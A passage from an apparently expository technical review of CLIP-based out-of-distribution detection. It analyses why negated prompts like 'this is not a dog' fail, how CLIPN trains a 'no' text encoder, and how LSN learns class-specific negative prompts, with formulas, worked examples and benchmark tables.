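$$p^{\text{no}}_i=\frac{e^{-s_i/\tau}}{e^{s_i/\tau}+e^{-s_i/\tau}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{2s_i/\tau}}$$

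When the negated embedding is the opposite of the positive one, the "no" probability only restates $s_i$. At $\tau=0.01$, the "no" probability for "dog" is about 9×10⁻²⁷ for the dog image, 4×10⁻²⁴ for the wolf and 2×10⁻¹⁵ for the brick wall, whose similarity to "dog" is 0.17. This order is correct, but the positive similarities already gave it. A detector that uses the negation of the best-matching class would therefore rank images exactly as the highest cosine does. Since the highest cosine accepts far more outliers than MCM on ImageNet, using opposites this way would be worse than using MCM without negation.

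Summing over all the negated prompts doesn't add information either, because the total still depends only on the K positive similarities. At a small temperature, it ranks images by roughly the sum of their highest and lowest positive similarities.

Unmodified CLIP is far from this case. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports cosines of 0.70 to 0.90 between prompts, whereas exact opposites have a cosine of −1. To make "not a dog" the opposite of "a dog", an encoder would have to place it far outside the region that its other texts occupy. Text and image vectors also sit in two separate cones (*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, 2026), so even a correct image-text match has a low cosine. For CIFAR-10 images and their own labels, *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) found that these cosines peak at around 0.25.

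However, training can push an encoder toward opposite vectors for a text and its negation. One of CLIPN's two training losses is lowest when each negated text points directly away from its positive partner. A formula from Hu and colleagues also gives opposite vectors when there are only two classes. They show that, given labelled images, the best single vector for a class is a weighted sum of that class's images minus a weighted sum of all the others, with the most weight on images that the current vectors get wrong. If the two classes are dogs and everything else, each vector adds the images that the other subtracts, with the same weights, so the two vectors are exact opposites.

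A negated prompt can therefore add something only if it departs from the opposite. If $n_i=-g_i+e_i$, the log-odds of "no" for that pair are

$$\frac{f\cdot n_i-s_i}{\tau}=\frac{f\cdot e_i-2s_i}{\tau}$$

and everything new is in $f\cdot e_i$. For example, $e_i$ might point towards grey fur and yellow eyes, which would raise the score of a wolf even when its similarity to "dog" is as high as a real dog's.

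If an encoder gives every negated prompt the same vector, those prompts act as one extra class. If that class matches every image equally well, the outlier score again depends only on how strongly the image matches the known class names. CoN-CLIP, the model retrained on captions in which the negation was always false, comes close to this. Sammani and colleagues found that it gives images a lower cosine similarity with negated queries than with any query that contains no negation. At a small temperature, the extra class would then receive almost no probability.

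### If CLIP understands every negation

A model that understood negation perfectly would have a different problem. Suppose dog is one of the K classes and wolf is not. For a photograph of a dog, K − 1 of the K negations are true (it isn't a cat, it isn't a horse, and so on), while for a photograph of a wolf all K are true. The two photographs therefore differ on only one negated prompt, "this is not a dog".

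Suppose every true text, positive or negated, has similarity $a$ to the image, every false one has similarity $b$, and $r=e^{-(a-b)/\tau}$. The outlier scores are

$$U_{\text{dog}}=\frac{K-1+r}{K(1+r)},\qquad U_{\text{wolf}}=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

and the gap between them is

$$U_{\text{wolf}}-U_{\text{dog}}=\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

which is never more than 1/K. When $r$ is close to zero, the scores are 0.67 and 1 with three known classes, but 0.999 and 1 with a thousand.

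A small gap does no harm by itself, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but noise can change that order. Suppose a false negation scores 0.10 lower than a true one on average, and each similarity has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. One negation is then an excellent detector if we know which one to use. If we average all K instead, the signal shrinks by a factor of K while the noise shrinks only by √K. With normally distributed errors, the AUROC of that average is as follows.

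| Known classes | AUROC of the average negation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% |
| 10 | 86.8% |
| 100 | 63.8% |
| 1,000 | 54.5% |

Errors that affect all of an image's similarities at once would make this worse, because averaging doesn't reduce them.

A useful score must therefore focus on the negation of the class that the image most resembles. The detector can use the positive prompts to find that class. For the wolf, the class is "dog", so the detector checks only "this is not a dog", which is true of the wolf and false of a real dog. If CLIP handled negation perfectly, choosing another class for the wolf wouldn't matter, since every negation is true of the wolf.

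Picking the wrong class does matter for images of known classes. If CLIP mistakes a husky for a malamute and both are on the list, the detector checks the prompt "this is not a malamute", which is true of the image, and rejects the husky. This would happen often on ImageNet, where Nie and colleagues list an accuracy of 68.53% for CLIP-B/16 with all 1,000 classes. With an encoder that understood negation perfectly, this rule would reject nearly a third of the known-class images.

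The detector can soften this rule by weighting each negation by the probability of its class, so that "this is not a husky" still counts when "malamute" comes first. CLIPN has both a strict and a weighted decision rule. Another option is to use the least-matching negation across all classes, as Nie and colleagues' score does. This doesn't rely on the classification, but it is more sensitive to noise. In the example above, the lowest of a wolf's 1,000 true negations would fall about 3.2 standard deviations (0.065) below their average by chance, while a false negation falls only 0.10 below.

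### Why "not a dog" is hard to hold in one vector

All of this assumes that a text encoder could place "not a dog" where it should go. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out, though, that "not X", taken strictly, correctly describes every image without X and should have a cosine near 1 with all of them. If two images each have a cosine of 0.95 with the same text, they must have a cosine of at least 0.805 with each other. Images of wolves, brick walls and daisies would therefore all have to be close together, but CLIP needs to keep them apart to classify them.

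Contrastive training makes this harder because it treats each caption as wrong for every other image in the batch. Kang and colleagues note that a caption like "An image without a turtle" is wrong for all those images only if every one of them contains a turtle. Otherwise, training pushes the caption away from images it describes correctly. To avoid this, Kang and colleagues made training captions that each mention something in the image as well as something absent from it.

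Two papers go further and argue that a single vector can't represent negation. Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, claim that no vector separates cat images from non-cat images by a positive margin. Their proof sketch takes $m$ non-cat images whose vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. No vector of length 1 can have a similarity above about $1/\sqrt{m}$ to all of them, and this limit falls to zero as $m$ grows.

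That much is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim, because the threshold between cats and non-cats can be negative. If non-cat images are at right angles to cats, the opposite of the "cat" vector has a similarity of 0 to them and about −1 to cats. The right-angle assumption also doesn't fit CLIP, whose image vectors are fairly similar to one another. If every pair of non-cat images had a cosine of 0.5, the same inequality would allow a text vector to have a similarity of up to about 0.71 with all of them, far higher than CLIP's text vectors reach even with images they describe correctly.

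Kang and colleagues set requirements for an ideal "not x". It should be less similar to "x" than to any other text. Also, "not x" and "not y" should be more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are, because out of M concepts, "not x" and "not y" are both true of M − 2, whereas "x" and "y" have none in common. They conclude that the first requirement, together with their others, forces "not x" to be the exact opposite of "x". The second requirement then fails, because "not x" and "not y" are only as similar to each other as "x" and "y" are.

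This conclusion also seems to depend on how the vectors are arranged. Elsewhere, Kang and colleagues assume that the concept vectors add up to roughly zero, which would make the sum of all the concepts except "dog" roughly the opposite of "dog". But vectors that share a cone don't add up to zero, and neither do 1,000 concept vectors at right angles to one another. In the right-angle case, the sum of all the concepts except "dog" has a cosine of 0 with "dog" and 0.03 with each of the others. Two such sums, each leaving out a different concept, have a cosine of 0.999 with each other. This satisfies both requirements, although "not a dog" matches each thing it describes only very weakly.

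Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues end up with a single vector themselves. For a caption of the form "A but not N", they define the set of acceptable images as a region near $e_a$, the vector for A, and outside a cap around $e_n$, the vector for N. They then score images by the direction through the middle of that region:

$$\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,e_n$$

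Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two text vectors, and $\alpha$ is the cap's angular radius. The method raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's COCO questions from 39.2% to 66.3%. On the VOC2007 questions whose correct answer is a denial, accuracy rose from 3.0% to 84.2%. The method doesn't retrain CLIP, but it does use a language model to split each caption into its two parts. That model was fine-tuned on small subsets of COCO and VOC2007.

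For a prompt that only denies something, the method uses "This is a photo" as the affirmative part. Suppose that text has a cosine of 0.8 with "a photo of a dog", and the edge of the cap is at a cosine of 0.9, which is within the recommended range. The vector for "not a dog" is then about 1.16 times the "photo" vector minus 0.21 times the "dog" vector. If the dog and wolf photographs both have a similarity of 0.22 to "This is a photo", the new vector scores 0.192 for the dog and 0.198 for the wolf. This ranks them correctly, which CLIP's own negated prompt often fails to do. But the difference comes entirely from their similarities to "dog", 0.30 and 0.27, so the exact opposite of the "dog" vector would rank them the same way with a larger gap. A vector built only from "photo" and "dog" can separate dogs from most other things, but it cannot recognise a wolf that matches "dog" as well as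 a dog does.

### Is the variety of non-dogs to blame?

Nie and colleagues suggest that "not a photo of a" may instead fail because countless features can show that an image is not a dog, and one prompt can't capture them all. Their method therefore learns three negative prompts for each class from images of the known classes, with a penalty that pushes the three apart.

We can explain why handwritten negated prompts fail without appealing to the variety of things that aren't dogs. A common shift would cancel out just as completely in a world that contained only dogs and wolves. The opposite of "dog" also separates dogs from many other things without describing any of them.

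If variety is the main obstacle, giving each class several different negative prompts should matter most, whereas if cancellation is, using a different negation for each class should matter most. Nie and colleagues' experiments with 100 ImageNet classes support the cancellation explanation. Removing the penalty that keeps a class's prompts apart raised average FPR95 only from 8.56% to 10.73%, while sharing the learned words across classes hurt detection far more. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of having different prompts, because a class's three prompts can still differ without the penalty.

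Variety probably matters more once the prompts are specific to their classes. In the same experiments, average FPR95 was 14.86% with one learned positive prompt, 15.21% with three, and 8.56% with one positive prompt plus the negative ones. A gain that large would be hard to explain if the negative prompts merely restated the positive similarities, as exact opposites do, so they must respond to something else in the images. Nie and colleagues give the example of a tiger, whose ears resemble a cat's. A prompt that responds to stripes would help to reject the tiger when "cat" is the known class, but rejecting a fox would require a different prompt.

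## How does CLIPN train CLIP to say no?

CLIPN leaves CLIP unchanged and adds a second text encoder for negated prompts. Wang, Li and colleagues presented the method in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* at ICCV 2023.

### A second text encoder

CLIPN adds a "no" text encoder to the image encoder and text encoder of an existing CLIP model. The "no" encoder starts as a copy of the ordinary text encoder. Training adjusts only this copy and a few small parameters around it, while the weights of the two original encoders stay frozen.

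CLIPN keeps the original encoders frozen, so it can still classify images of the known classes as well as the CLIP model it starts from. This avoids the loss of accuracy that Xiao and colleagues measured in some retrained models. But freezing the encoders also keeps the image vectors the same, so if CLIP gives images of a wolf and a dog almost the same vector, no text encoder can separate them.

The "no" text encoder has an easier task than models retrained to handle negation in general. Those models have to detect whether a sentence negates anything, and if so, what. Every text given to the "no" encoder is negated, so the encoder only has to place it correctly relative to the images.

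### How the training captions deny things

CLIPN is trained on CC-3M, a dataset of about three million captioned web images. For each image, training also uses a false text, made by negating the caption. In the simpler version of the method, Wang and colleagues wrote a pool of templates, such as "a photo without {}" and "a photo not containing {}", and one is picked at random each time. For example, the caption "a dog on a beach" might become "a photo without a dog on a beach".

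In the other version, Wang and colleagues replace the negating words "a photo without" with 16 trainable vectors. A text encoder turns each word or part of a word into a vector before it processes the sentence, and the trainable vectors go in front of those for the caption. The same 16 vectors are used for every caption, so they act as a general-purpose "no", though they don't correspond to readable words.

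Training lasts ten epochs (passes through the data), or roughly 15,000 steps with batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs. Wang and colleagues tested the model from the final epoch instead of choosing the best one. This matters in a zero-shot method because choosing the best would require comparing the models from different epochs on known-class images and outliers.

At test time, class names replace captions. CLIPN adds up the vectors from all the templates to get one ordinary vector and one "no" vector per class. The research group warns on its GitHub account, xmed-lab, that the wording of the class prompts affects the results.

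### Learning which denials are true

The image-text binary-opposite loss trains the "no" encoder to distinguish true denials from false ones. For every image in a batch, it treats the denial of the image's own caption as false and the denials of all other captions as true.

Let $f_i$ be the vector of image $i$, $g_j$ the ordinary vector of caption $j$, and $n_j$ the "no" encoder's vector for the denial of caption $j$, all of length 1. CLIPN compares each caption only with its own denial:

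$$p^{\text{no}}_{ij}=\frac{e^{f_i\cdot n_j/\tau}}{e^{f_i\cdot g_j/\tau}+e^{f_i\cdot n_j/\tau}}$$

A value above 0.5 means that the denial fits the image better than the caption does. The temperature $\tau$ is also trained. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

$$L_{\text{image-text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\left(1-p^{\text{no}}_{ii}\right)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\log p^{\text{no}}_{ij}$$

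In an invented example with $\tau=0.01$, a photograph of a dog on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.24 to the denial of that caption. The "no" probability is then about 0.002, which is correctly low and adds almost nothing to the loss. The same photograph has a similarity of 0.12 to "a bowl of soup" and 0.10 to its denial. The "no" probability is only 0.12, although the photograph shows no soup, so training moves the vector for "no bowl of soup" closer to the photograph.

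A batch of 2,048 pairs has 2,048 denials that count as false and about 4.2 million that count as true. The loss averages the two groups separately, so one false denial has as much weight as 2,047 true ones. If all denials had equal weight, the encoder could reach a low loss by placing every denial close to every image.

Some of these labels are wrong. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs on beaches, the loss treats "no dog on a beach" as true of one of them. Such errors should be rare for long, specific captions and more common for short ones.

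A bigger weakness is that most of the true denials are easy. A random batch pairs the dog photograph with "no bowl of soup" far more often than with "no wolf", so few training pairs involve the fine distinctions needed to detect near outliers.

### Pushing each caption and its denial apart

The text semantic-opposite loss doesn't involve images. It is lowest when the ordinary vector and the "no" vector of each caption point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues print it as

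$$\frac{1}{N}\left(2-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|g_i-n_i\|\right)$$

They write that it falls to 0 when every pair is opposite, but the printed formula doesn't. Two opposite vectors of length 1 are a distance of 2 apart, so the sum is 2N and the result is 2/N − 2, or almost −2 for a batch of 2,048. To reach 0, the 2 has to stand inside the sum:

$$L_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(2-\|g_i-n_i\|\right)$$

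The mistake doesn't affect training, because the two formulas differ only by a constant. With the corrected formula, a caption and a denial with a cosine of 0.8 have a loss of 1.37, and a pair at right angles has a loss of 0.59. CLIPN's total loss is the sum of the image-text loss and the text loss.

### Why the two losses conflict

The losses conflict because CLIP's similarities are positive even when a text doesn't fit the image. Ming and colleagues give rough values for a test with 100 ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist images as outliers. An outlier's second-highest similarity to a known class was about 0.23, and its similarities to the remaining classes were on average no more than about 0.03 lower.

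Suppose the dog photograph has a similarity of 0.20 to "a bowl of soup". If the "no" vector were the exact opposite of the caption's vector, its similarity to the photograph would be −0.20, so the true denial would fit much worse than the false caption. If this held for every unrelated caption at $\tau=0.01$, the image-text loss would be about 40, whereas the text loss can never exceed 2. Training therefore strongly discourages exact opposites. They would also add no information, because their similarities would be the positive similarities with the sign flipped.

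A "no" text can have a text loss near zero and still match the image as well as the caption does. If the caption and image have a cosine similarity of 0.20, the angle between them is 78.5°. A "no" vector at the same angle on the other side of the image is 157° from the caption, so its text loss is only 0.04, but its similarity to the image is also 0.20. Turning it a few degrees towards the image makes it match the image better than the caption does.

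The real compromise is harder than this, because the same "no" vector has to match thousands of unrelated images at once. It must also match the caption's own image less closely than the caption does.

### Does CLIPN learn negation?

The "no" encoder learns a second set of text vectors that should match an image when the ordinary text does not. Neither loss refers to the meaning of "no". The labels depend only on which caption belongs to which image, so the encoder could learn from the same labels if the template were "a photo with".

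The losses may allow the "no" encoder to output the same vector for every caption. CLIP's text vectors lie close together, so a single vector could point away from nearly all of them. If that vector had a similarity of 0.22 to every image, it would match an image better than most unrelated captions do and worse than most correct ones. The "no" encoder would then act as a fixed cutoff on CLIP's ordinary similarity.

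Wang and colleagues plotted the similarities of dog images to "dog", "cat", "no dog" and "no cat". With unmodified CLIP, the four groups overlap. They conclude that CLIPN matches images with "no" texts well, but they point to a low similarity between dog images and "no cat" in CLIPN's plot, which should be high because "no cat" is true of a dog image. They may have meant "no dog". If so, the plot would be evidence that the "no" texts differ between classes.

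### Two ways to reach a decision

For each of the C known classes, CLIPN computes a test image's ordinary softmax probability $p_j$ and its "no" probability $p^{\text{no}}_j$. Wang and colleagues propose two rules for combining them.

Competing-to-win uses only the "no" probability for the class with the highest $p_j$. If that probability is above 0.5, the method classifies the image as an outlier. The familiarity score is one minus the same probability.

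Agreeing-to-differ uses all the classes and creates an extra one, number C+1, for outliers:

$$p_{C+1}=1-\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(1-p^{\text{no}}_j\right)p_j=\sum_{j=1}^{C}p_j\,p^{\text{no}}_j$$

The two forms are equal because the $p_j$ add up to 1. The outlier class's probability includes part of each known class's probability, in proportion to that class's "no" probability. CLIPN labels the image an outlier if $p_{C+1}$ is larger than every $p_j$, and the familiarity score is $1-p_{C+1}$.

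In a diagram of the method, the known classes are cow, cat and fish, and the test image shows a dog. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Known class | $p_j$ | $p^{\text{no}}_j$ | Passed to the outlier class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Fish | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.85 |

Both rules reject the dog. Competing-to-win rejects it because the "no" probability for "cat" is 0.80. Agreeing-to-differ rejects it because 0.85 exceeds 0.55, the largest known-class probability.

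The rules can also give different results, for example when CLIP mistakes a husky for a malamute. Suppose it gives the photograph probabilities of 0.52 for malamute, 0.47 for husky and 0.01 for cat, with "no" probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.99. Competing-to-win checks only the "no" probability for malamute and rejects the photograph. Agreeing-to-differ gives the outlier class a probability of 0.42, less than the 0.52 for malamute, and accepts the photograph. Wang and colleagues designed agreeing-to-differ for cases like this, in which no class is clearly ahead.

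Agreeing-to-differ can also catch outliers that competing-to-win misses. Suppose an image of a fox gets probabilities of 0.35 for cow, 0.40 for cat and 0.25 for fish, with "no" probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.90. Competing-to-win accepts the image as a cat. Agreeing-to-differ gives the outlier class a probability of 0.55 and rejects the image, because it uses CLIP's uncertainty between the known classes as well as the "no" probabilities.

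Agreeing-to-differ can wrongly reject images when many classes are similar. For example, if CLIP divides its probability evenly among ten dog breeds, the largest $p_j$ is 0.1, and the method rejects an image of a dog if the "no" probabilities for those breeds average more than 0.1.

Wang and colleagues call both rules threshold-free, which would help someone who has no known-class images to set a threshold with. However, AUROC and FPR95 evaluate the familiarity scores, not the decisions these rules make. The only count of those decisions, on small CIFAR images, covers just the outliers that CLIPN wrongly accepted, so a detector that rejected every image would get a perfect result.

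### The ImageNet results and a mismatch in CLIP weights

Wang and colleagues used the standard test, which has 1,000 ImageNet classes and four outlier datasets. In 2023, CLIPN with agreeing-to-differ had the best average of the methods they compared. The table shows averages for the ViT-B/16 image encoder. It also includes a result from Ming and colleagues for the highest cosine score, which Wang and colleagues call MaxLogit.

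| Detector | Training data of the CLIP model | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 83.59% | 69.08% |
| MCM | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 90.76% | 42.74% |
| Highest cosine | LAION-2B | 88.82% | 52.49% |
| CLIPN, competing-to-win | LAION-2B | 86.35% | 38.59% |
| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | LAION-2B | 93.10% | 31.10% |

The better rule beats MCM by 2.34 points of AUROC and 11.64 points of FPR95. The ICCV abstract of *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* reports smaller leads of 1.1 and 7.37 points, so the numbers changed between versions of the paper.

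A more serious problem with the comparison to MCM is that the two methods used different CLIP models. Wang and colleagues built CLIPN on a model trained on the public dataset LAION-2B, from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They copied MCM's figures from Ming and colleagues, who had used OpenAI's original model. CLIPN's lead over MCM therefore combines the effects of the "no" encoder and the different weights.

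The table reports the highest cosine with both models, which gives an idea of how much the weights matter. With the LAION-2B model, its AUROC is 5.2 points better and its FPR95 is 16.6 points better, and both differences are larger than CLIPN's lead over MCM. Some of the improvement may come from different prompt templates, since Ming and colleagues found that averaging several templates lowered MCM's FPR95 by about 3 points with a larger CLIP model.

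MCM's performance can vary a lot between models. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), which examines why rankings of zero-shot detectors don't transfer, reports that MCM's FPR95 was 47.2%, 36.3% and 16.5% with three vision-language models. The known classes (200 bird species) and the outliers were the same each time.

The results for individual collections suggest where CLIPN's lead is most trustworthy. The table gives FPR95 for the same detectors:

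| Outliers | Highest cosine, OpenAI | Highest cosine, LAION-2B | MCM, OpenAI | CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 61.66% | 60.88% | 30.91% | 23.94% |
| SUN | 64.39% | 44.83% | 37.59% | 26.17% |
| Places | 63.67% | 55.54% | 44.69% | 33.45% |
| Textures | 86.61% | 48.72% | 57.77% | 40.83% |

CLIPN's lead over MCM is largest on Textures, where the change of weights also helped the highest cosine most. On iNaturalist, the change of weights made almost no difference to the highest cosine, and few of the supposed outliers are mislabelled. CLIPN's 7-point lead there is therefore probably the best evidence that it improves on MCM, though it is the smallest of its leads on the four datasets.

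With the same weights, agreeing-to-differ lowers average FPR95 from 52.49% for the highest cosine to 31.10%, a large improvement but over a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues also tested the highest softmax probability with the LAION-2B model and got an AUROC of only 74.68%. MCM uses the same formula, so they probably used CLIP's own small temperature instead of MCM's default of 1. The fairest comparison would have been MCM at its default temperature with the LAION-2B model.

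Results for competing-to-win show that the "no" encoder does more than apply a fixed cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, this rule would rank images exactly as the highest cosine does, but its FPR95 is about 14 points better and its AUROC about 2.5 points worse. The "no" encoder therefore helps at the usual threshold, but the lower AUROC means it must hurt at others.

With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, agreeing-to-differ reached an AUROC of 90.53% and an FPR95 of 40.07%. The best baseline AUROC was 86.41% and the best baseline FPR95 was 63.32%, from two different methods that both used the LAION-2B model. Wang and colleagues give no MCM result for this encoder.

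### Which parts of CLIPN matter

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of CLIPN with one part removed or replaced. These are their AUROC figures for agreeing-to-differ with ViT-B/16, with averages added:

| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text loss only, learned tokens | 93.08% | 91.61% | 89.52% | 89.83% | 91.01% |
| Both losses, handwritten templates | 92.75% | 91.55% | 92.15% | 89.65% | 91.53% |
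| Both losses, learned tokens | 95.27% | 93.93% | 90.93% | 92.28% | 93.10% |

Adding the text loss raised the average by 2.1 points, even though it conflicts with the image-text loss. Replacing the handwritten templates with learned tokens added 1.6 points but slightly worsened the result on Textures. The tokens helped competing-to-win more, raising its average from 81.05% to 86.35%.

The version with handwritten templates still has a trained "no" encoder, so its 91.53% is weak evidence of how well handwritten negated prompts would work in unmodified CLIP. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version with an untrained copy of the text encoder, which would show how much of CLIPN's performance comes from training and how much from the decision rule.

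Differences of one or two points are also close to the variation between training runs. In three runs that xmed-lab lists with identical settings, agreeing-to-differ had an average AUROC of 92.62%, 94.32% and 93.42%, and an average FPR95 of 32.78%, 26.02% and 29.57%. On Textures, FPR95 ranged from 34.73% to 45.12%. Both changes probably help, since the ablation figures average three runs and most of the collections improved, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

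The three runs on GitHub average 93.45% AUROC and 29.46% FPR95, slightly better than the published results. xmed-lab attributes the improvement to an extra "no" prompt that averages the learned ones. But the published figures fall within the range of the three runs, so chance could also explain the difference.

### What the extra encoder costs

Training CLIPN is cheaper per step than training CLIP, because only the "no" encoder needs updating. In the ViT-B/32 version, that encoder has 37.8 million parameters, against about 126 million for all of CLIP. Wang and colleagues measured the time and memory for one training step with 16 images:

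| Image encoder | CLIP | CLIPN |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.22 s, 5.86 GB | 0.14 s, 4.16 GB |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.58 s, 18.91 GB | 0.24 s, 6.62 GB |

The researchers trained CLIPN on four consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. With 64 images per step, training the ViT-L/14 version of CLIPN needs 8.31 GB, while ordinary CLIP training runs out of memory.

For a user choosing a detector, though, the relevant comparison is with MCM, which needs no training. A "no" encoder also works only with the image encoder it was trained for, so switching to a different CLIP model means training a new "no" encoder. Miyai and colleagues note that the extensive pre-training may limit how well CLIPN scales, but that once trained, it works in a wide range of domains, with results comparable to few-shot methods.

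CLIPN needs very little extra computation or storage at test time. The text vectors depend only on the class names, so the system computes them once and stores them. For ImageNet, this adds 1,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, or about half a million numbers. Each new image still goes through the image encoder only once.

### CLIPN's place in later comparisons

CLIPN remains a common baseline. Hu and colleagues compared their 2026 method with it and with many newer ones. In recent results on the ImageNet test, CLIPN still outperforms MCM and several few-shot methods, but it is well behind the best detectors that use negative labels, some of which have an average AUROC above 95% and an FPR95 below 20% without training an encoder. Later comparisons often copy CLIPN's published figures, so the uncertainty about the weights also applies to them.

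Wang and colleagues state two limits of CLIPN. They haven't shown that it can find unfamiliar objects or regions within an image. They also don't know how well it works on specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs, because CLIP's own ability on such images is uncertain.

The second limit could be serious. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* reports that when the known set was EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, MCM accepted between 98.9% and 99.8% of one outlier collection with each of three models. CLIPN relies on the same kind of frozen image vectors and class-name similarities, and its "no" encoder was trained on general web photographs.

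## Can negative prompts be learned from images of the known classes?

Several research groups train negative prompts instead of writing them by hand (e.g. "this is not a dog"). They keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen and adjust only the input vectors that take the place of words. Training needs labelled images of the known classes, so these methods are not zero-shot. The first two methods below, LSN and NegPrompt, use 16 to 128 images per class in their main experiments, and no outliers.

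### Training a prompt instead of writing one

Both methods build on CoOp, which researchers designed to improve ordinary classification. CoOp replaces "a photo of a" with a row of trainable vectors and keeps the class name at the end:

$$[v_1, v_2, \dots, v_L, \text{name}_c]$$

For each training image, CoOp computes the softmax over the known classes and adjusts the vectors to raise the probability of the correct class. A later version, CoCoOp, also adds a correction that a small network computes from the image.

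These positive prompts already detect outliers much better than MCM does. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and the usual four outlier collections, Nie and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 13.58% for CoOp and 14.86% for CoCoOp, compared with 32.58% for MCM. Because MCM uses no training images, the benefit of learned negative prompts is best measured against trained positive prompts.

### How LSN trains a separate negation for each class

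Nie and colleagues' method, LSN ("Learn to Say No"), learns three negative prompts for each class. Each prompt consists of 16 trainable vectors and the class name. The negative prompts for "dog" should match dog images poorly and images of every other known class well.

Let $f$ be the image vector and $n_c$ the vector of a negative prompt for class $c$. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the loss is

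$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-f\cdot n_y/\tau}}{\sum_{c}e^{-f\cdot n_c/\tau}}$$

(The published formula also has $1/\tau$ in every exponent, which cancels.) The loss is an ordinary classification loss with the sign of the similarities reversed, so it is low when the image matches its own class's negative prompt much less than it matches the other classes' negative prompts.

Suppose a dog image has similarities of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.23 to the negative prompts for "dog", "cat" and "horse". At LSN's training temperature of 0.05, the fraction is 0.55. Training lowers the "dog" similarity and raises the other two, pushing the "cat" similarity up slightly harder because it is lower than the "horse" one.

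If each $n_c$ were the exact opposite of the positive vector for class $c$, this loss would equal CoOp's at the same temperature, so the loss alone doesn't force the negative prompts to encode anything new. It is also never computed on images of wolves if "wolf" isn't a known class. The method therefore relies on wolves sharing whatever distinguishes cats and horses from dogs.

The orthogonality penalty is meant to make the three prompts for a class respond to different features. With $n_{c,i}$ as the vector of the $i$-th negative prompt for class $c$, it is

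$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(n_{c,i},n_{c,j})\right|$$

The penalty is zero when the three vectors are at right angles. LSN multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the first loss. If the code follows the formula, the penalty is strong. With 100 classes and a cosine of 0.8 between prompts, it adds 24 to the loss, while guessing among the classes gives a loss of only 4.6. Since CLIP's text vectors normally lie close together, the penalty pushes the negative prompts well away from ordinary sentences.

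### Combining the positive and negative probabilities

At test time, LSN takes the highest softmax probability among the positive prompts and subtracts the lowest one among the negative prompts:

$$S(x)=\max_c\frac{e^{f\cdot g_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{f\cdot g_j/\tau}}-\min_c\frac{e^{f\cdot n_c/\bar{\tau}}}{\sum_j e^{f\cdot n_j/\bar{\tau}}}$$

Here $g_c$ is the positive vector for class $c$, $\tau$ is 1 and $\bar{\tau}$ is 5. The first term is the MCM score. A known image should match one negative prompt much less than the others, which makes the second term small and the familiarity score high. Nie and colleagues write the formula with one negative prompt per class and do not specify how the three are combined.

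At these high temperatures, the second term mostly measures how far the worst-matching negative prompt falls below the average one. For the dog and wolf in the earlier table, MCM's scores at $\tau=1$ differ by only 0.0023. Suppose the dog's similarities to the three negative prompts are 0.14, 0.22 and 0.23, and the wolf's are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23. LSN then scores the dog 0.0240 and the wolf 0.0191, a gap of 0.0049, about twice MCM's. But if the wolf's similarity to the negative prompt for "dog" is also 0.14, the second term is the same for both images and doesn't widen the gap.

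### The class name hardly matters

Nie and colleagues compared prompts that all classes share with prompts that each class learns separately, and also removed the class names. These are averages for the test with 100 ImageNet classes:

| Prompts used | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, shared, with name | 14.86% | 97.06% |
| Positive, separate for each class, with name | 16.61% | 96.89% |
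| Positive, separate for each class, without name | 23.22% | 96.12% |
| Negative, shared, with name | 81.27% | 82.27% |
| Negative, separate for each class, with name | 21.94% | 95.47% |
| Negative, separate for each class, without name | 22.48% | 95.43% |

The shared negative prompt is the trained equivalent of "this is not a", because only the class name changes. Even after training on known-class images, it accepts 81.27% of outliers, far more than untrained MCM. Changing the wording before the name is apparently not enough to make CLIP's text encoder reverse the name's meaning.

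Giving each class its own vectors lowers FPR95 to 21.94%, and then removing the class name from the prompt raises it by only about half a point. A prompt without the class name can't negate that name. For example, the negative prompt for dogs is connected to dogs only because training made it match dog images less than images of the other known classes. LSN therefore learns a description of each class's surroundings, based on the other known classes. In effect, it trains an image classifier on CLIP's frozen image vectors and uses the text encoder to produce the classifier's weights.

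Positive prompts depend more on the class name. Removing it raises FPR95 from 16.61% to 23.22%, presumably because CLIP already associates the word "dog" with much of what a dog looks like.

### What the negative prompts add

Another set of results for the same 100 classes shows how much each part of LSN contributes. All the trained versions use CoCoOp. The middle columns show FPR95 for two of the four outlier collections.

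| Version | iNaturalist | SUN | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompts only | 11.76% | 14.28% | 14.86% | 97.06% |
| Three positive prompts | 11.37% | 15.24% | 15.21% | 97.04% |
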